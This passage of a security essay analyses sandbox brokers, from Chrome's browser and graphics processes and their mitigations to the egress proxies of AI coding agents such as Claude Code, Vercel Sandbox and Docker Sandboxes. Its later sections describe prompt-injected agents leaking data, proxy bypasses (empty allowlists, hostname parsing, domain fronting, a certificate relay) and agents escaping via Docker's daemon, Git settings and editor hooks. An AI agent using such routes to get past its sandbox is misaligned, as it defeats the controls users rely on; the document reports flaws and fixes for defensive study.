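The number of broker failures among the five depends on how "broker" is defined. Charrier and colleagues write that none of the five was generic to the browser sandbox, and they class CVE-2025-2783 as an operating-system escape because it exploited a peculiarity of Windows. The peculiarity was in Windows, but the missing check belonged in Chrome's IPC code, and Google added it there without a change to Windows. CVE-2025-2783 was therefore a broker failure, and it was the only one of the five if "broker" means only the browser process.

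But the graphics process also fits the usual definition of a broker, because it carries out the renderer's requests using access the renderer lacks. If we include it, brokers account for four of the five escapes. The Android system service could be counted as the fifth, since it also received a message from a renderer and had far greater privileges. But that service is part of the operating system and serves every app on the phone, and a definition that includes it would leave few escapes that could count against the claim. Four of five is the most reasonable figure. Three of those four went through graphics code, which suggests that looking only at the browser process would miss most of the problem.

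None of the five escapes went straight from the renderer to the kernel, whereas many in Ritter's list did. This may be a real change, or it may reflect which cases the review describes. The review counted 39 operating-system zero-days in 2025 but did not report how many were used to escape a browser. Techzine reports eight exploited Chrome zero-days that year, and only three of the five escapes are among them. The other two exploited flaws in Android and in Qualcomm's library, so a count of Chrome's own flaws would again have missed them.

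Charrier and colleagues take the low share of browser zero-days as a sign that browsers have become harder to attack. They also believe attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count too.

### Early evidence from 2026

By June 2026 Google had fixed five Chrome zero-days that attackers were already using. One of them, CVE-2026-5281, was a use-after-free in Dawn, Chrome's graphics layer. Google gave no details of the attacks, but SecurityWeek notes that attackers often use such flaws to escape the sandbox or run code. SecurityWeek thinks attackers probably combined the latest of the five, CVE-2026-11645, with a sandbox escape, but nobody has publicly identified one.

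AI has probably increased the number of flaws that defenders find. Google found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Chrome within a few months, and SecurityWeek says the surge is most likely due to AI, though Google had not disclosed its tools. The total is not broken down by component, so it doesn't show whether brokers have a disproportionate share of the flaws. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that a team trying to measure how much AI could speed up its work on browser exploits found its first vulnerability in the graphics process at the beginning of March 2026. One flaw from one team is weak evidence, but most of the named escapes of 2025 came from the same component.

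### Flaws at the boundary between components

In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) used ordinary programs to study why the boundary between trusted and untrusted code fails so often. They examined what would happen if developers split an existing program into isolated parts without redesigning the interface between them. Several research systems split programs this way automatically, for instance by moving an image library into a separate process.

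The researchers built a fuzzer called ConfFuzz that tests programs without splitting them. It works at the point where a split would go and treats one side as if an attacker controlled it. As the program runs, ConfFuzz alters the data the hostile side sends across, including function arguments and results and any memory the two sides share. If the other side crashes, the fuzzer checks whether the crash is new and then looks for the smallest set of alterations that causes it.

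Lefeuvre and colleagues applied ConfFuzz to 25 applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations. They recorded 15,371 crashes from 629 distinct flaws. Only three combinations had none. More than three-quarters had at least one flaw that let the hostile side write to the other side's memory. The researchers also tested OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that several earlier projects had isolated to protect its secret keys. Those projects had drawn the boundary in two different places, and at each one a single flaw was enough to extract the keys.

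The number of functions in an interface had almost no relation to the number of flaws (the correlation was below 0.1). The complexity of the data mattered more. The interface between the Apache web server and its add-on modules has only one function in the combination tested, yet it had 71 flaws, because that function gives the module a structure with over 75 fields, most of them pointers to other parts of the server. Moving the boundary to a library inside the same module reduced flaws by a factor of 5.5. In all three combinations without flaws, data flows only to the untrusted side, as when a program sends entries to a logging library and gets nothing back.

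This complicates the argument that large brokers are weaker because they offer more to attack. Lefeuvre and colleagues measured the size of interfaces, not the amount of code behind them, so a browser process with millions of lines may still have more errors than OpenSSH's small monitor. But their result suggests that accepting fewer kinds of message would make a broker little safer if the remaining ones carry complicated objects.

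We can't infer from the 629 flaws how many a browser's broker has. Most of the tested interfaces were not designed to separate parties that distrust each other, whereas Chromium's developers assume the renderer is hostile when they design theirs. ConfFuzz detects only crashes, so it would not have found the handle flaws, which caused none. The researchers also tested most programs in a single configuration and often reached only part of the interface, so the programs probably contain more flaws than the researchers found.

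Their test of the web server Nginx is closer to a real broker. Nginx's own developers divided it into low-privilege workers that handle network traffic and a privileged master process that supervises them. ConfFuzz found a flaw about ten years old through which a compromised worker could corrupt the master's memory. An attacker could have done little with it, because of tight limits on which bytes would change. But it had been in a widely used program for almost as long as the 2015 flaws in OpenSSH's monitor.

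Lefeuvre and colleagues also found that in about a third of the combinations with an untrusted library or module, the hostile component crashed more than one other component, mostly because a trusted one had received bad data and passed it on. They point out that the component in the middle may not know enough about the data to check it. Chrome's broker was in this position in CVE-2025-2783, when it passed a renderer's number to Windows. The number was dangerous only because of how a Windows function interpreted it, which the documentation did not mention.

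Lefeuvre and colleagues advise against sharing handles between components. They recommend that components exchange file paths and open the files themselves, because it is hard to determine which side should release a shared handle and when. Hardy gave nearly the opposite advice, which was to pass a token instead of a name. A renderer could not follow Lefeuvre and colleagues' advice, because Windows would block it from opening the file.

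## How browser makers narrowed what the broker exposes

In a sample of 100 recent high-severity flaws in Chrome, Google (2022) found more in the browser process than in the renderer. Its engineers believe those in the browser process are typically harder to exploit, because the attacker has less control over its memory layout.

Browser makers have tried to reduce the number of flaws in the privileged process and to limit what an attacker gains from each one. Their measures differ in which of the four kinds of broker failure they address.

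### Fewer and simpler requests

The most direct measure is to limit the requests the renderer can make. Chromium's developers tell programmers not to define a request until there is code to carry it out, and to leave Android-only features out of the interfaces on other systems. Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* also rules out extra message channels from websites to the browser process. All such messages have to go through Mojo, where reviewers check each interface definition. Even with these restrictions, a browser still needs a great many requests.

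For the requests that remain, the message format can rule out some errors. If a message describes a point in space as a list of numbers, an attacker can send two numbers or four instead of three. Chromium's reviewers note that with exactly three named fields, even a malicious sender cannot send the wrong number of values. Mojo can also discard a malformed value before it reaches the handler.

The handler still has to treat the values that get through as hostile. For example, multiplying an image's width by its height can produce a number too large for the program to store, and the program may then reserve too little memory. Mozilla's *IPC & remote decoding* likewise tells reviewers of Firefox's media code that the parent process should check every size, index and handle it receives from a child. These checks prevent memory errors and some wrong policy decisions, but only if the programmer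 knows which values are dangerous. Programmers did not know this in the case of the handle flaws of March 2025.

The browser process also avoids becoming a confused deputy by identifying the renderer's site from the connection instead of the message, as it does for cookies. Chromium's developers recommend extending this idea to other resources. The renderer asks for a capability, the browser process applies its policy once, and the renderer can then act only within the capability's limits. This is close to Hardy's remedy, but it depends on the browser process's records, and the developers warn of subtle timing errors in the function that looks up a renderer's current site.

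Such rules can miss a flaw for years. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an AI system at the company found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. A compromised renderer could trick the browser process into reading the user's local files, something Chromium's designers had set out to prevent in 2008.

### Illustration: 200 interfaces or 20

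Suppose a browser process offers 200 interfaces, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With 20 interfaces, it is about 9.5%.

Flaws in different interfaces are not independent, because the interfaces share code and programmers make the same assumptions in each. The Chrome handle flaw was in Mojo, which carries the messages for every interface, so removing 180 interfaces might not have helped. In the extreme case, a single shared error determines whether all the interfaces are unsafe or none are. The chance of a usable flaw would then be 0.5% with either 200 interfaces or 20.

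Flaws are also more likely in some interfaces than in others. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that the complexity of the data crossing a boundary mattered far more than the number of functions. A browser maker that removed 180 simple interfaces and kept the 20 most complicated would gain much less than calculated.

### Separate processes with less authority

Site isolation reduces a renderer's excess authority by limiting it to the data of one site. It doesn't make the renderer harder to take over, and it adds no protection for the user's files, which the sandbox already protected. It also gives attackers a new reason to target the browser process, which they must now deceive or take over to reach another site's data.

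Some processes still handle data from many sites. Chromium's network service parses complex data from any machine on the internet and is written in C++, a language without memory safety. Chromium's developers call it "a large, soft target". They have considered running a separate network process for each site, which would greatly reduce the harm from a compromise but require far more processes.

Graphics code is difficult to confine because it needs access to the graphics driver. On Windows, Chrome's graphics process runs at the "low" integrity level, with more privilege than the renderers and less than the browser process. Mozilla announced in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) that Firefox would get a separate, sandboxed graphics process on every operating system that year. Mozilla therefore stopped counting flaws in graphics code as full sandbox escapes, and now reserves its highest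 reward for attacks that compromise the parent process.

Mozilla's new classification is reasonable if the graphics sandbox contains attackers. Such a sandbox can force an attacker to find one more flaw, as happened in two of the 2025 attacks on Chrome.

### The Rule of Two

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* also limits code that reads complicated data to at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege. The security team will generally not approve a feature that has all three. The rule mainly targets memory errors. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs obviously involved memory corruption.

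The PNG image format, for example, is complicated enough that its decoders have had memory errors. A developer who needs a PNG image in the browser process can have a sandboxed process convert it to a plain bitmap first, as Chromium already did with website icons in 2008. The developer could also use a decoder written in a memory-safe language, or accept only images with cryptographic proof of a trusted origin.

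The code that unpacks Mojo messages in the browser process is an exception to the rule. It is written in C++ and reads untrusted data with high privilege. Chromium's developers accept this risk because the code has to be fast and is easy to fuzz. They also admit that some existing code breaks the rule, including the network process on Windows, which has no sandbox by default.

The developers write that their insistence on the rule also prevents colleagues from shipping some features. The rule provides little guidance on policy, so a browser process can parse a request safely and then carry it out when it should have refused.

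### Review and fuzzing

Human review is one of the few measures that can catch a wrong policy decision or excess authority. Chromium requires a security reviewer for even simple changes to IPC. The reviewer asks which processes are communicating, what new abilities the change gives the less trusted one, and what an attacker could do with malicious input. This usually requires reading the code on both sides, so the developers discourage submitting an interface before the code behind it exists.

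Chromium's developers acknowledge that large features are hard to judge one change at a time. Google's security team also describes how a small, unrelated change can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable. Google now has AI models examine each proposed change, and in May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

Fuzzing finds memory errors well and doesn't require knowledge of the policy. Google still considers it especially effective for bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact. But a fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss a well-formed request that the browser process wrongly grants.

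Even together, these methods missed many bugs. With AI's help, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The total covers the whole browser, so we can't tell how many of the bugs were in its brokers.

### MiraclePtr

The largest group of browser-process flaws in Google's sample of 100 was use-after-free errors, in which code keeps using a pointer (a stored memory address) after the program has released that memory. Often one programmer makes a reasonable assumption about how long an object will last, and a later change makes it false. An attacker who can fill the released memory with chosen data may be able to control what the program does next.

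MiraclePtr, which Google introduced in Chrome's browser process in 2022, makes these errors much harder to exploit. Google's engineers explain the method, which works as follows:

1. Programmers replace ordinary pointers with a special type. Google converted more than 15,000 before the launch.
2. Chrome's memory allocator, the code that hands out and reclaims memory, attaches a hidden counter to each piece of memory.
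3. The counter goes up when a special pointer starts to refer to that memory, and down when one stops.
4. When the program releases the memory, the allocator checks the counter. If it is zero, the memory becomes available for reuse.
5. If it is above zero, the allocator puts the memory in quarantine and overwrites its contents with a fixed pattern.
6. Code that later uses an old pointer finds the pattern instead of an attacker's data, and the program usually crashes.
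7. The memory leaves quarantine when the counter reaches zero.

MiraclePtr leaves use-after-free errors in the code, but in most cases an attacker can only use them to crash the browser. Google (2024) reviewed 168 reports of such errors outside the renderers and found that MiraclePtr had neutralized 57% of them, compared with a forecast of 50%. Most of the remaining errors involve pointers that MiraclePtr does not cover, such as those in third-party libraries. MiraclePtr also does not protect against writes past the end of a buffer or wrong policy decisions.

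The crashes have also helped Google find bugs. Google learned of six critical flaws in the standard version of Chrome in one year, and discovered five of them while investigating MiraclePtr crash reports. Attackers later exploited one flaw found this way against users of another Chromium-based browser, whose maker had not yet shipped the fix.

The main drawback is memory use, which rose by 5.5% to 8% in the browser process on desktop computers and by about 2% on Android. Across all of Chrome's processes, it rose by 1% to 3%. Each counter takes only four bytes, but the allocator provides blocks in fixed sizes, so adding a counter to a 4,096-byte request can require a 5,120-byte block. Most measures of speed did not change, and Google judged the few slowdowns too small for users to notice.

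Google plans to accept a larger slowdown in the graphics process, where it is deploying a related technique called MiracleObject. It hopes the technique will neutralize up to 90% of use-after-free flaws on that process's main thread.

### Memory-safe languages

Chrome's browser process now reads JSON, a common data format, with a parser written in Rust rather than C++. Google's security team expects protections like MiraclePtr to bring diminishing returns within a few years and regards Rust as the long-term solution. But the vast majority of Chromium's code is still C++. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its guarantees in marked sections. Chromium requires these sections to be small, documented and enclosed in a safe interface.

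Another reason Google gives for adopting Rust is that complex new features could run inside the browser process without a sandbox. This would satisfy the Rule of Two, but it would also put more code in the broker. If Gough is right that the remaining bugs will be logic bugs, each feature added this way could contain some, and an attacker who exploited one could gain the browser's full privileges.

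### Quark, a browser with a proved kernel

The measures described so far make flaws less likely or less harmful. Jang, Tatlock and Lerner tried to rule some out by proof in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (2012). Their browser, Quark, has a small kernel that acts as the broker. Each tab runs in its own sandboxed process and can reach anything outside the sandbox only through the kernel.

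The researchers wrote the kernel, which has fewer than a thousand lines, in Coq, a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs about programs. They proved three main properties:

- One tab cannot affect how the kernel deals with another.
- Only tabs belonging to a site can read or change that site's cookies.
- The address bar shows the correct address, and a tab cannot alter it on its own.

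The proof did not have to cover WebKit, the existing rendering engine that Quark uses, which has around a million lines of code. The three properties hold even if an attacker controls WebKit completely, because every request still has to pass through the kernel. A proof of this kind can also rule out wrong policy decisions, which MiraclePtr and Rust cannot. For example, Quark's kernel could not give a bank's cookies to a tab displaying an email.

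However, the proof assumes there are no errors in Coq's proof checker, the compiler that turns the kernel into a working program, the operating system, or the sandbox around the tabs. It also assumes that the researchers correctly described what each system call does. A mistaken belief about Windows, like the one behind Chrome's handle flaw, could go undetected in such a proof.

Quark also had to give up features. It could display complex sites such as Gmail, but it did not support third-party cookies, which belong to a site other than the one in the address bar and which many websites relied on at the time. Each new feature that touches the kernel may need new proofs, and a commercial browser adds features constantly. Quark is therefore good evidence that a broker with a few kinds of request can have a proved policy, but much weaker evidence that Chrome's browser process could have one.

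### Whether escapes have become rarer or dearer

If these measures work, escapes should be rarer or cost more to develop. The low number of known browser attacks in 2025 is encouraging, though attackers may have become better at hiding. They may also have moved to easier targets, since Charrier and colleagues counted 39 zero-days in operating systems that year, up from 31 in 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* that the sixth Chrome zero-day exploited in 2026 was in V8, the JavaScript engine. V8 runs inside the renderer, so that flaw was not a broker failure.

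Rewards roughly indicate what an escape is worth to the browser's maker. Google's base reward for a flaw was $2,000 in 2012, according to the Chromium Blog. In 2025 Google paid $250,000 to researchers who demonstrated a complete attack on Chrome, including the sandbox escape, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. These rewards were for different things, so the increase does not measure how much harder escapes became.

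In 2026, after a surge of reports written with AI, Google cut its base reward for memory errors to $500 (SecurityWeek, *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*). It still offered up to $250,000 for a complete attack, and the same amount for a way around MiraclePtr. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google raised the base reward back to $2,000 in October. An error that lets an attacker control what is written to memory can now earn up to $20,000 in the browser, graphics or network process, compared with $8,000 in a renderer. Google evidently still considers flaws in its privileged processes more valuable, but ordinary flaws had become so easy to find that it briefly paid much less for them.

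The work needed to develop an escape has fallen sharply in at least one case. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company XBOW used AI agents running a publicly available OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days. The AI charges came to about $40,000, and Google paid the full $250,000 reward. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the attack with the agents, estimates that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. The six days followed months of preparation, including a first attack that took two months, and people still chose the targets and decided how to combine the flaws.

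XBOW needed three flaws, so Chrome's layers made the attack more complicated. The last flaw was in the crash handler, a helper that runs outside the sandbox. Narrowing what the browser process exposes does not protect the other privileged programs around it.

### The objection that splitting creates more boundaries

Moving work out of the browser process creates new boundaries, and Lefeuvre and colleagues showed how often boundaries fail. A separate graphics process, for example, must accept commands from renderers and exchange messages with the browser process. Each connection needs its own checks, and a developer may wrongly assume that the process at the other end has already made them. Mozilla plans to define rewards for attacks between more pairs of processes, which suggests that it takes these boundaries seriously.

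Still, a flaw matters less in a process that can do little. Splitting a broker is worthwhile when the new process has much less authority than the old one and exchanges simple data with it. The PNG decoder is the clearest case, because an attacker who takes it over gains a process with almost no access and can send back only a bitmap. Chrome's network process on Windows is a much weaker case, because although it is separate from the browser process, it runs without a sandbox and so keeps most of the authority that the split could have removed.

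## Network proxies in Claude Code and Vercel Sandbox

An AI agent's egress proxy only decides which hosts a program may contact, whereas Chromium's browser process must decide whether to allow many kinds of request. Even so, flaws in the network controls of Claude Code, Vercel Sandbox and Docker Sandboxes became known in 2025 and 2026. None of the flaws described here involved a memory error.

Such flaws matter even when the rest of the sandbox works. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), written for the cloud company Vercel, gives the example of an agent that reads a repository with hidden instructions to upload private data. Tuttle writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". The program can upload the data over an open network connection without breaking out of its virtual machine, and this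 leak still counts as a sandbox escape.

### How a connection leaves the sandbox

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through the proxy. They find it using environment variables, settings a program passes to the programs it starts. Anthropic lists npm and Git over HTTPS among the tools that read these variables. Most database drivers and the plain ssh program ignore them, so they cannot connect even to a host on the allowlist.

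Like the patched Windows functions in Chromium, the variables keep existing programs working but give no protection themselves. They don't help a database client that can't use the proxy. Anthropic's documented workaround is to exclude the client's command from the sandbox, which lets it run with the user's full access. If the excluded command is a script in the project directory, Claude can edit the script before it runs.

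Users can approve a new host for the session or permanently. Since version 2.1.271, Claude Code's auto mode has used a narrower grant. Claude submits each command with a list of the extra hosts the command needs, a second AI model reviews both together, and the grant ends when the command finishes. This reduces excess authority, but an injected prompt may already control the agent that writes the list, so the protection depends on the reviewing model.

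Vercel Sandbox runs untrusted code in a small virtual machine on Vercel's servers. Its egress proxy, which Vercel calls a firewall, runs on the host, the real machine underneath the virtual one. The host redirects outgoing connections and name lookups through the firewall, so programs don't need to be configured to use it. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, this works even for connections to hosted Postgres databases, as long as they are encrypted.

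Vercel's firewall lets everything through by default, and to restrict it the user has to choose a full block or a list of permitted destinations. The user can also change the policy while the code runs, so a sandbox can install its packages with open access and then lose the network before any untrusted code starts. Chromium's broker fixes each target's policy before the target starts, which is easier to reason about but would not suit an agent that needs the network only during setup.

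### What the proxy can check

TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts most web traffic. A proxy that forwards this traffic without decrypting it can check which host the client asked for and which address the connection goes to, but not the page, the account or the data.

A client normally sends the host's name in plain text when it starts a TLS connection. Vercel's firewall checks this name against the allowlist and forwards allowed connections without decrypting them. Like Claude Code's proxy, the firewall therefore relies by default on the untrusted program to give its true destination.

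A program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it gives an allowed hostname in the part of the connection that the proxy reads and a different one inside the encrypted request. Large hosting providers serve many customers from the same machines, so if a provider accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that the user never allowed. Vercel says that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall does not prevent them by default. Vercel recommends allowing only hostnames whose servers host nothing else. Anthropic's deployment guide describes the same weakness in Claude Code's proxy and suggests that anyone who needs a stronger guarantee use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

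Data can leak even when the hostname is truthful. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so a rule that allows github.com gives access to an attacker's repository as well as the user's. Docker warns of the same problem in its own agent sandboxes, where broad domains carry other users' content and can be used to leak data. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers at the security company Lasso demonstrated this kind of leak in NemoClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined. The attacks abused GitHub, npm and other approved tools, not a conventional software vulnerability. They worked because the policy gave the agent far more authority than its task required.

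Anthropic has become more cautious in describing these limits. A May 2026 version of its *Sandboxing* documentation listed as a benefit that a hijacked agent "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers", but warned further down the page that broad domains and domain fronting could let data out. The October version omits that claim and describes the sandbox as reducing risk but "not a complete isolation boundary".

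### Two flaws in Claude Code's proxy

Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on sandbox-runtime, an open-source library. Two flaws in the library let sandboxed commands reach hosts that the user had not allowed.

An empty list of allowed domains was meant to block all network access. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) explains that sandbox-runtime did not properly enforce this restriction, so sandboxed code could still make outside requests. Version 0.0.16 of the library fixed the error. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the fix was released on November 26, 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available. The public advisory followed on December 4.

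INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at only 1.8 out of 10. The score may be low because an attacker needs code in the sandbox to exploit the flaw. But sandboxes exist to contain hostile code, and for users with an empty list the network restriction was effectively off.

The other flaw occurred because the proxy and the operating system parsed the same hostname differently. If the policy allowed any host under google.com, a sandboxed program could supply a malformed name that the proxy parsed as a host under google.com but the operating system parsed as a different host. The proxy would then approve the connection, which would go to the other host.

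The proxy checks the host it parses from a string against the allowlist, but the connection goes to the host that the name resolver parses from the same string. The policy therefore holds only if, for every string the proxy accepts, the resolver's host is also on the allowlist. Tests with ordinary names won't expose a violation, because the proxy and the resolver parse those names the same way, but an attacker needs only one string that they parse differently. A broker can avoid the problem by rejecting every malformed name, much as Mojo can discard a malformed value before it reaches a handler.

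Aonan Guan, who reported the hostname flaw, says it lasted from the sandbox's general release on October 20, 2025 until Claude Code 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the flaw, published a fix in the sandbox-runtime repository on March 27, and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan's report arrived on April 3, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. By either account, the flaw was in the released product for more than five months.

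Guan mainly objects to how Anthropic handled disclosure. Anthropic did not mention the hostname flaw in its release notes or give it a CVE number, the identifier that public vulnerability catalogues use. The empty-list flaw did get a number, but Anthropic assigned it to sandbox-runtime, a library that most Claude Code users have never heard of. A team that had relied on an empty list would not have learned that its sandbox had been open, so it would have had no reason to look for leaked data or replace its keys. In its reply, as SecurityWeek reports it, Anthropic establishes who found the hostname flaw first but does not address this complaint.

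### Vercel's firewall and an approved server that passed on data

Vercel's engineers knew about both kinds of error. Tuttle lists network paths that security models have failed to cover, including an allowlist that allows all traffic when it is empty and a hostname that two components interpret differently. The list also includes a trusted package service that becomes a relay, and a package service was the broker involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. In Vercel's own firewall, an empty policy blocks all traffic.

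That block includes name lookups. A lookup sends the requested name to an outside server, so a program can leak data by putting it in the name. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines. Docker's allowlist covered web requests, but its name server forwarded any name without checking the policy. Vercel filters lookups as well as connections, with one documented exception. A policy that allows ranges of addresses but no domains leaves lookups unrestricted, even if all the addresses are private.

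In *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that in August 2026 Vercel set aside up to $1 million for researchers who could escape the sandbox. The programme covered the firewall as well as the virtual machine, so Vercel evidently treats both as security boundaries.

In October the AI security startup AIR published a way around the firewall. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, describes the method in general terms: it exploits how servers validate digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. The certificate then triggered a request that could carry data out to an unapproved server controlled by the attacker. The sandbox itself never contacted the attacker's server, so its traffic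 looked normal.

The approved server acted as a confused deputy because it used its own network access on the sandboxed program's behalf. Vercel's firewall could not observe this last step.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, called the leak very hard to patch and said that Vercel had asked for time because it was still unclear how to do so. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak but could not rule that out, especially since the flaw appeared to be old.

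### Wrong decisions by working proxies

In the empty-list flaw, the hostname flaw and AIR's finding, a working proxy let data reach a place the user had meant to block. The attacker did not need to corrupt the proxy's memory or take control of it, so rewriting the proxies in a memory-safe language would not have prevented any of the three. The same was true of the browser handle flaws of March 2025.

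However, the mistakes were of different kinds, and some are harder to find than others. Claude Code misinterpreted its own policy when the list was empty, and a single test of that setting would have exposed the error. The hostname flaw came from misinterpreting the request. A fuzzer like ConfFuzz would have missed it, but a tester could give the same strings to the proxy and the resolver and compare the results. AIR's path depends on what a third party's server does after the connection, so testing Vercel's firewall alone would not reveal it.

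AIR's finding is also the hardest to blame on the broker, because arguably the firewall applied its policy correctly and the approved server failed. But Vercel describes the firewall as a critical tool for preventing data exfiltration, and Tuttle counts every permitted destination as part of the security boundary. By that standard, allowing the connection was wrong, even though it followed the allowlist.

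These cases support the claim that brokers are the weak point, since none of them required a flaw in the kernel or the virtual machine. They also fit the view of Anthropic's engineers about home-built layers, since both Claude Code flaws were in the company's own network code. But three findings, all from researchers who were examining proxies, don't show how often proxies fail compared with other components. The reports do not identify any attack that used these flaws.

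### Proxies that hold credentials

Agents often need to log in to services, for example to push code to GitHub or call an AI model. The simplest method is to put the access key in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox. Any program there can then read the key and send it elsewhere, and whoever receives it can use it long after the sandbox has stopped. Claude Code's default settings carry this risk, because sandboxed commands can read most of the files on the user's computer, including credential files.

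Several companies now keep the key in the egress proxy instead. Vercel's version works as follows:

1. The developer gives the key to the firewall and specifies which hosts should receive it.
2. The firewall creates a certificate authority, which issues certificates, for that one sandbox, and the sandbox trusts it.
3. A program in the sandbox sends a request without the key.
4. The firewall decrypts the request. It can do this because the sandbox accepts the firewall's certificate in place of the real server's.
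5. If the request matches the developer's rules, the firewall adds the key.
6. The firewall opens a new encrypted connection to the real server and forwards the request.

Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar design, also with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. In Claude Code's variant, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key in outgoing requests. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without it, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the key is not exposed.

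Other defaults in Claude Code are less safe. A user can ask Claude Code to hide only the secret part of a file by describing what the secret looks like. If the description matches nothing, commands can by default read the whole file. And if the user does not say which hosts should receive a key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every host on the allowlist.

Even if a hijacked agent never sees a key, it can still misuse it by asking the proxy to do anything that the key and the proxy's rules permit. Tuttle therefore recommends keys with only as much authority as the work requires. Rules in Vercel's firewall can limit a key to certain paths or types of request. Other requests still reach the server, but without the key, unless the developer adds a separate rule to block them.

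The cloud version of Claude Code goes further for Git. Inside the sandbox, Git has only a credential with limited scope. According to Anthropic, a proxy outside the sandbox checks this credential and the content of the request, for example to make sure that the agent is pushing to the branch the user configured. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass. This design is close to Hardy's idea of a capability, because the credential in the sandbox carries little authority of its own. It also requires a proxy that can interpret Git requests, whereas a general egress proxy only has to check hostnames.

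These designs make the proxy a more valuable target. An attacker who takes over any egress proxy gains network access and can see where traffic goes. If the proxy holds credentials, the attacker also gets the keys and can read the decrypted requests. The attack surface also grows because the proxy has to parse whole requests from untrusted code instead of just a hostname. Under Chromium's Rule of Two, such a parser would have to be written in a memory-safe language.

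A flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed that an attacker may not need to take over the proxy. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, explains that Docker promises to keep developers' keys out of the sandbox. A proxy on the host adds the keys to outgoing requests, and a "kit", a packaged configuration for an agent, specifies where each key should go. Kits can come from third parties, so Docker asks the developer to approve a kit's use of a key.

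The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Docker recorded the approved destinations but never consulted the record. The proxy checked only whether the developer had approved some use of a service's key, then sent the key wherever the kit's current version specified. A kit's author could therefore obtain approval for a legitimate version and change the destination in an update. Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a test server. Deleting the sandbox did not revoke the approval.

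This was another wrong decision by a working broker, which acted as a confused deputy for the kit. Claude Code avoids this particular mistake by ignoring any instructions in a project's own files about where to send keys, because an outsider may have written those files.

Docker introduced the flaw with the consent system on September 15, 2026, and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30. There were no reports of attacks. Kennedy rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rated it 5.6, both medium under the newest scoring standard. Their scores differ because they disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that a stolen key unlocks. That harm could be considerable, because a typical developer's GitHub token allows changes to their repositories. The theft would also have been hard to notice, because Docker's log showed the connection as allowed but didn't show that the proxy had added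 a key.

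## Docker, Git and editor extensions on the coding agent's host

Anthropic, Vercel and Docker built their egress proxies to take requests from untrusted code, so each has a policy, even if a flawed one. But many coding agents run on a developer's own computer, alongside programs whose makers expected only the developer to use them. Docker's daemon starts containers for any program that can reach its socket. Git runs helper programs named in a project's settings. Editor extensions search a project for tools and run the ones they find. Each of these programs becomes an unintended broker when a sandboxed agent can send it requests or write files that it later trusts.

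*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarizes seven findings from Pillar Security. They affect Cursor, a code editor built for programming with AI; Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, command-line agents from OpenAI and Google; and Antigravity, Google's AI development tool. In almost every case, a program outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had written, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox.

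| Product | Trusted component on the host | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's daemon | The sandbox left the daemon reachable | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0; OpenAI paid a reward but classed it as informational; Google's team considered it documented |
| Cursor | Git integration | The sandbox protected a file name instead of Git's actual settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
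| Cursor | Python extension | The extension ran a file that the agent could replace | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Hook engine, which runs commands at set points in the agent's work | The engine took commands from a file that the agent could write | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Task runner | A list of protected files left one out | Google downgraded it and did not patch it |
| Antigravity | Launch Services, which opens programs on macOS | The sandbox allowed whatever it did not forbid | Google downgraded it and did not patch it |
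| Codex CLI | Git | Codex approved a command by its name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

Pillar's summary lists the Docker finding as fixed, but it is fixed only in Cursor. The version numbers for Cursor's Docker and Python flaws come from two later NVD records, *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) and *CVE-2026-73217* (2026).

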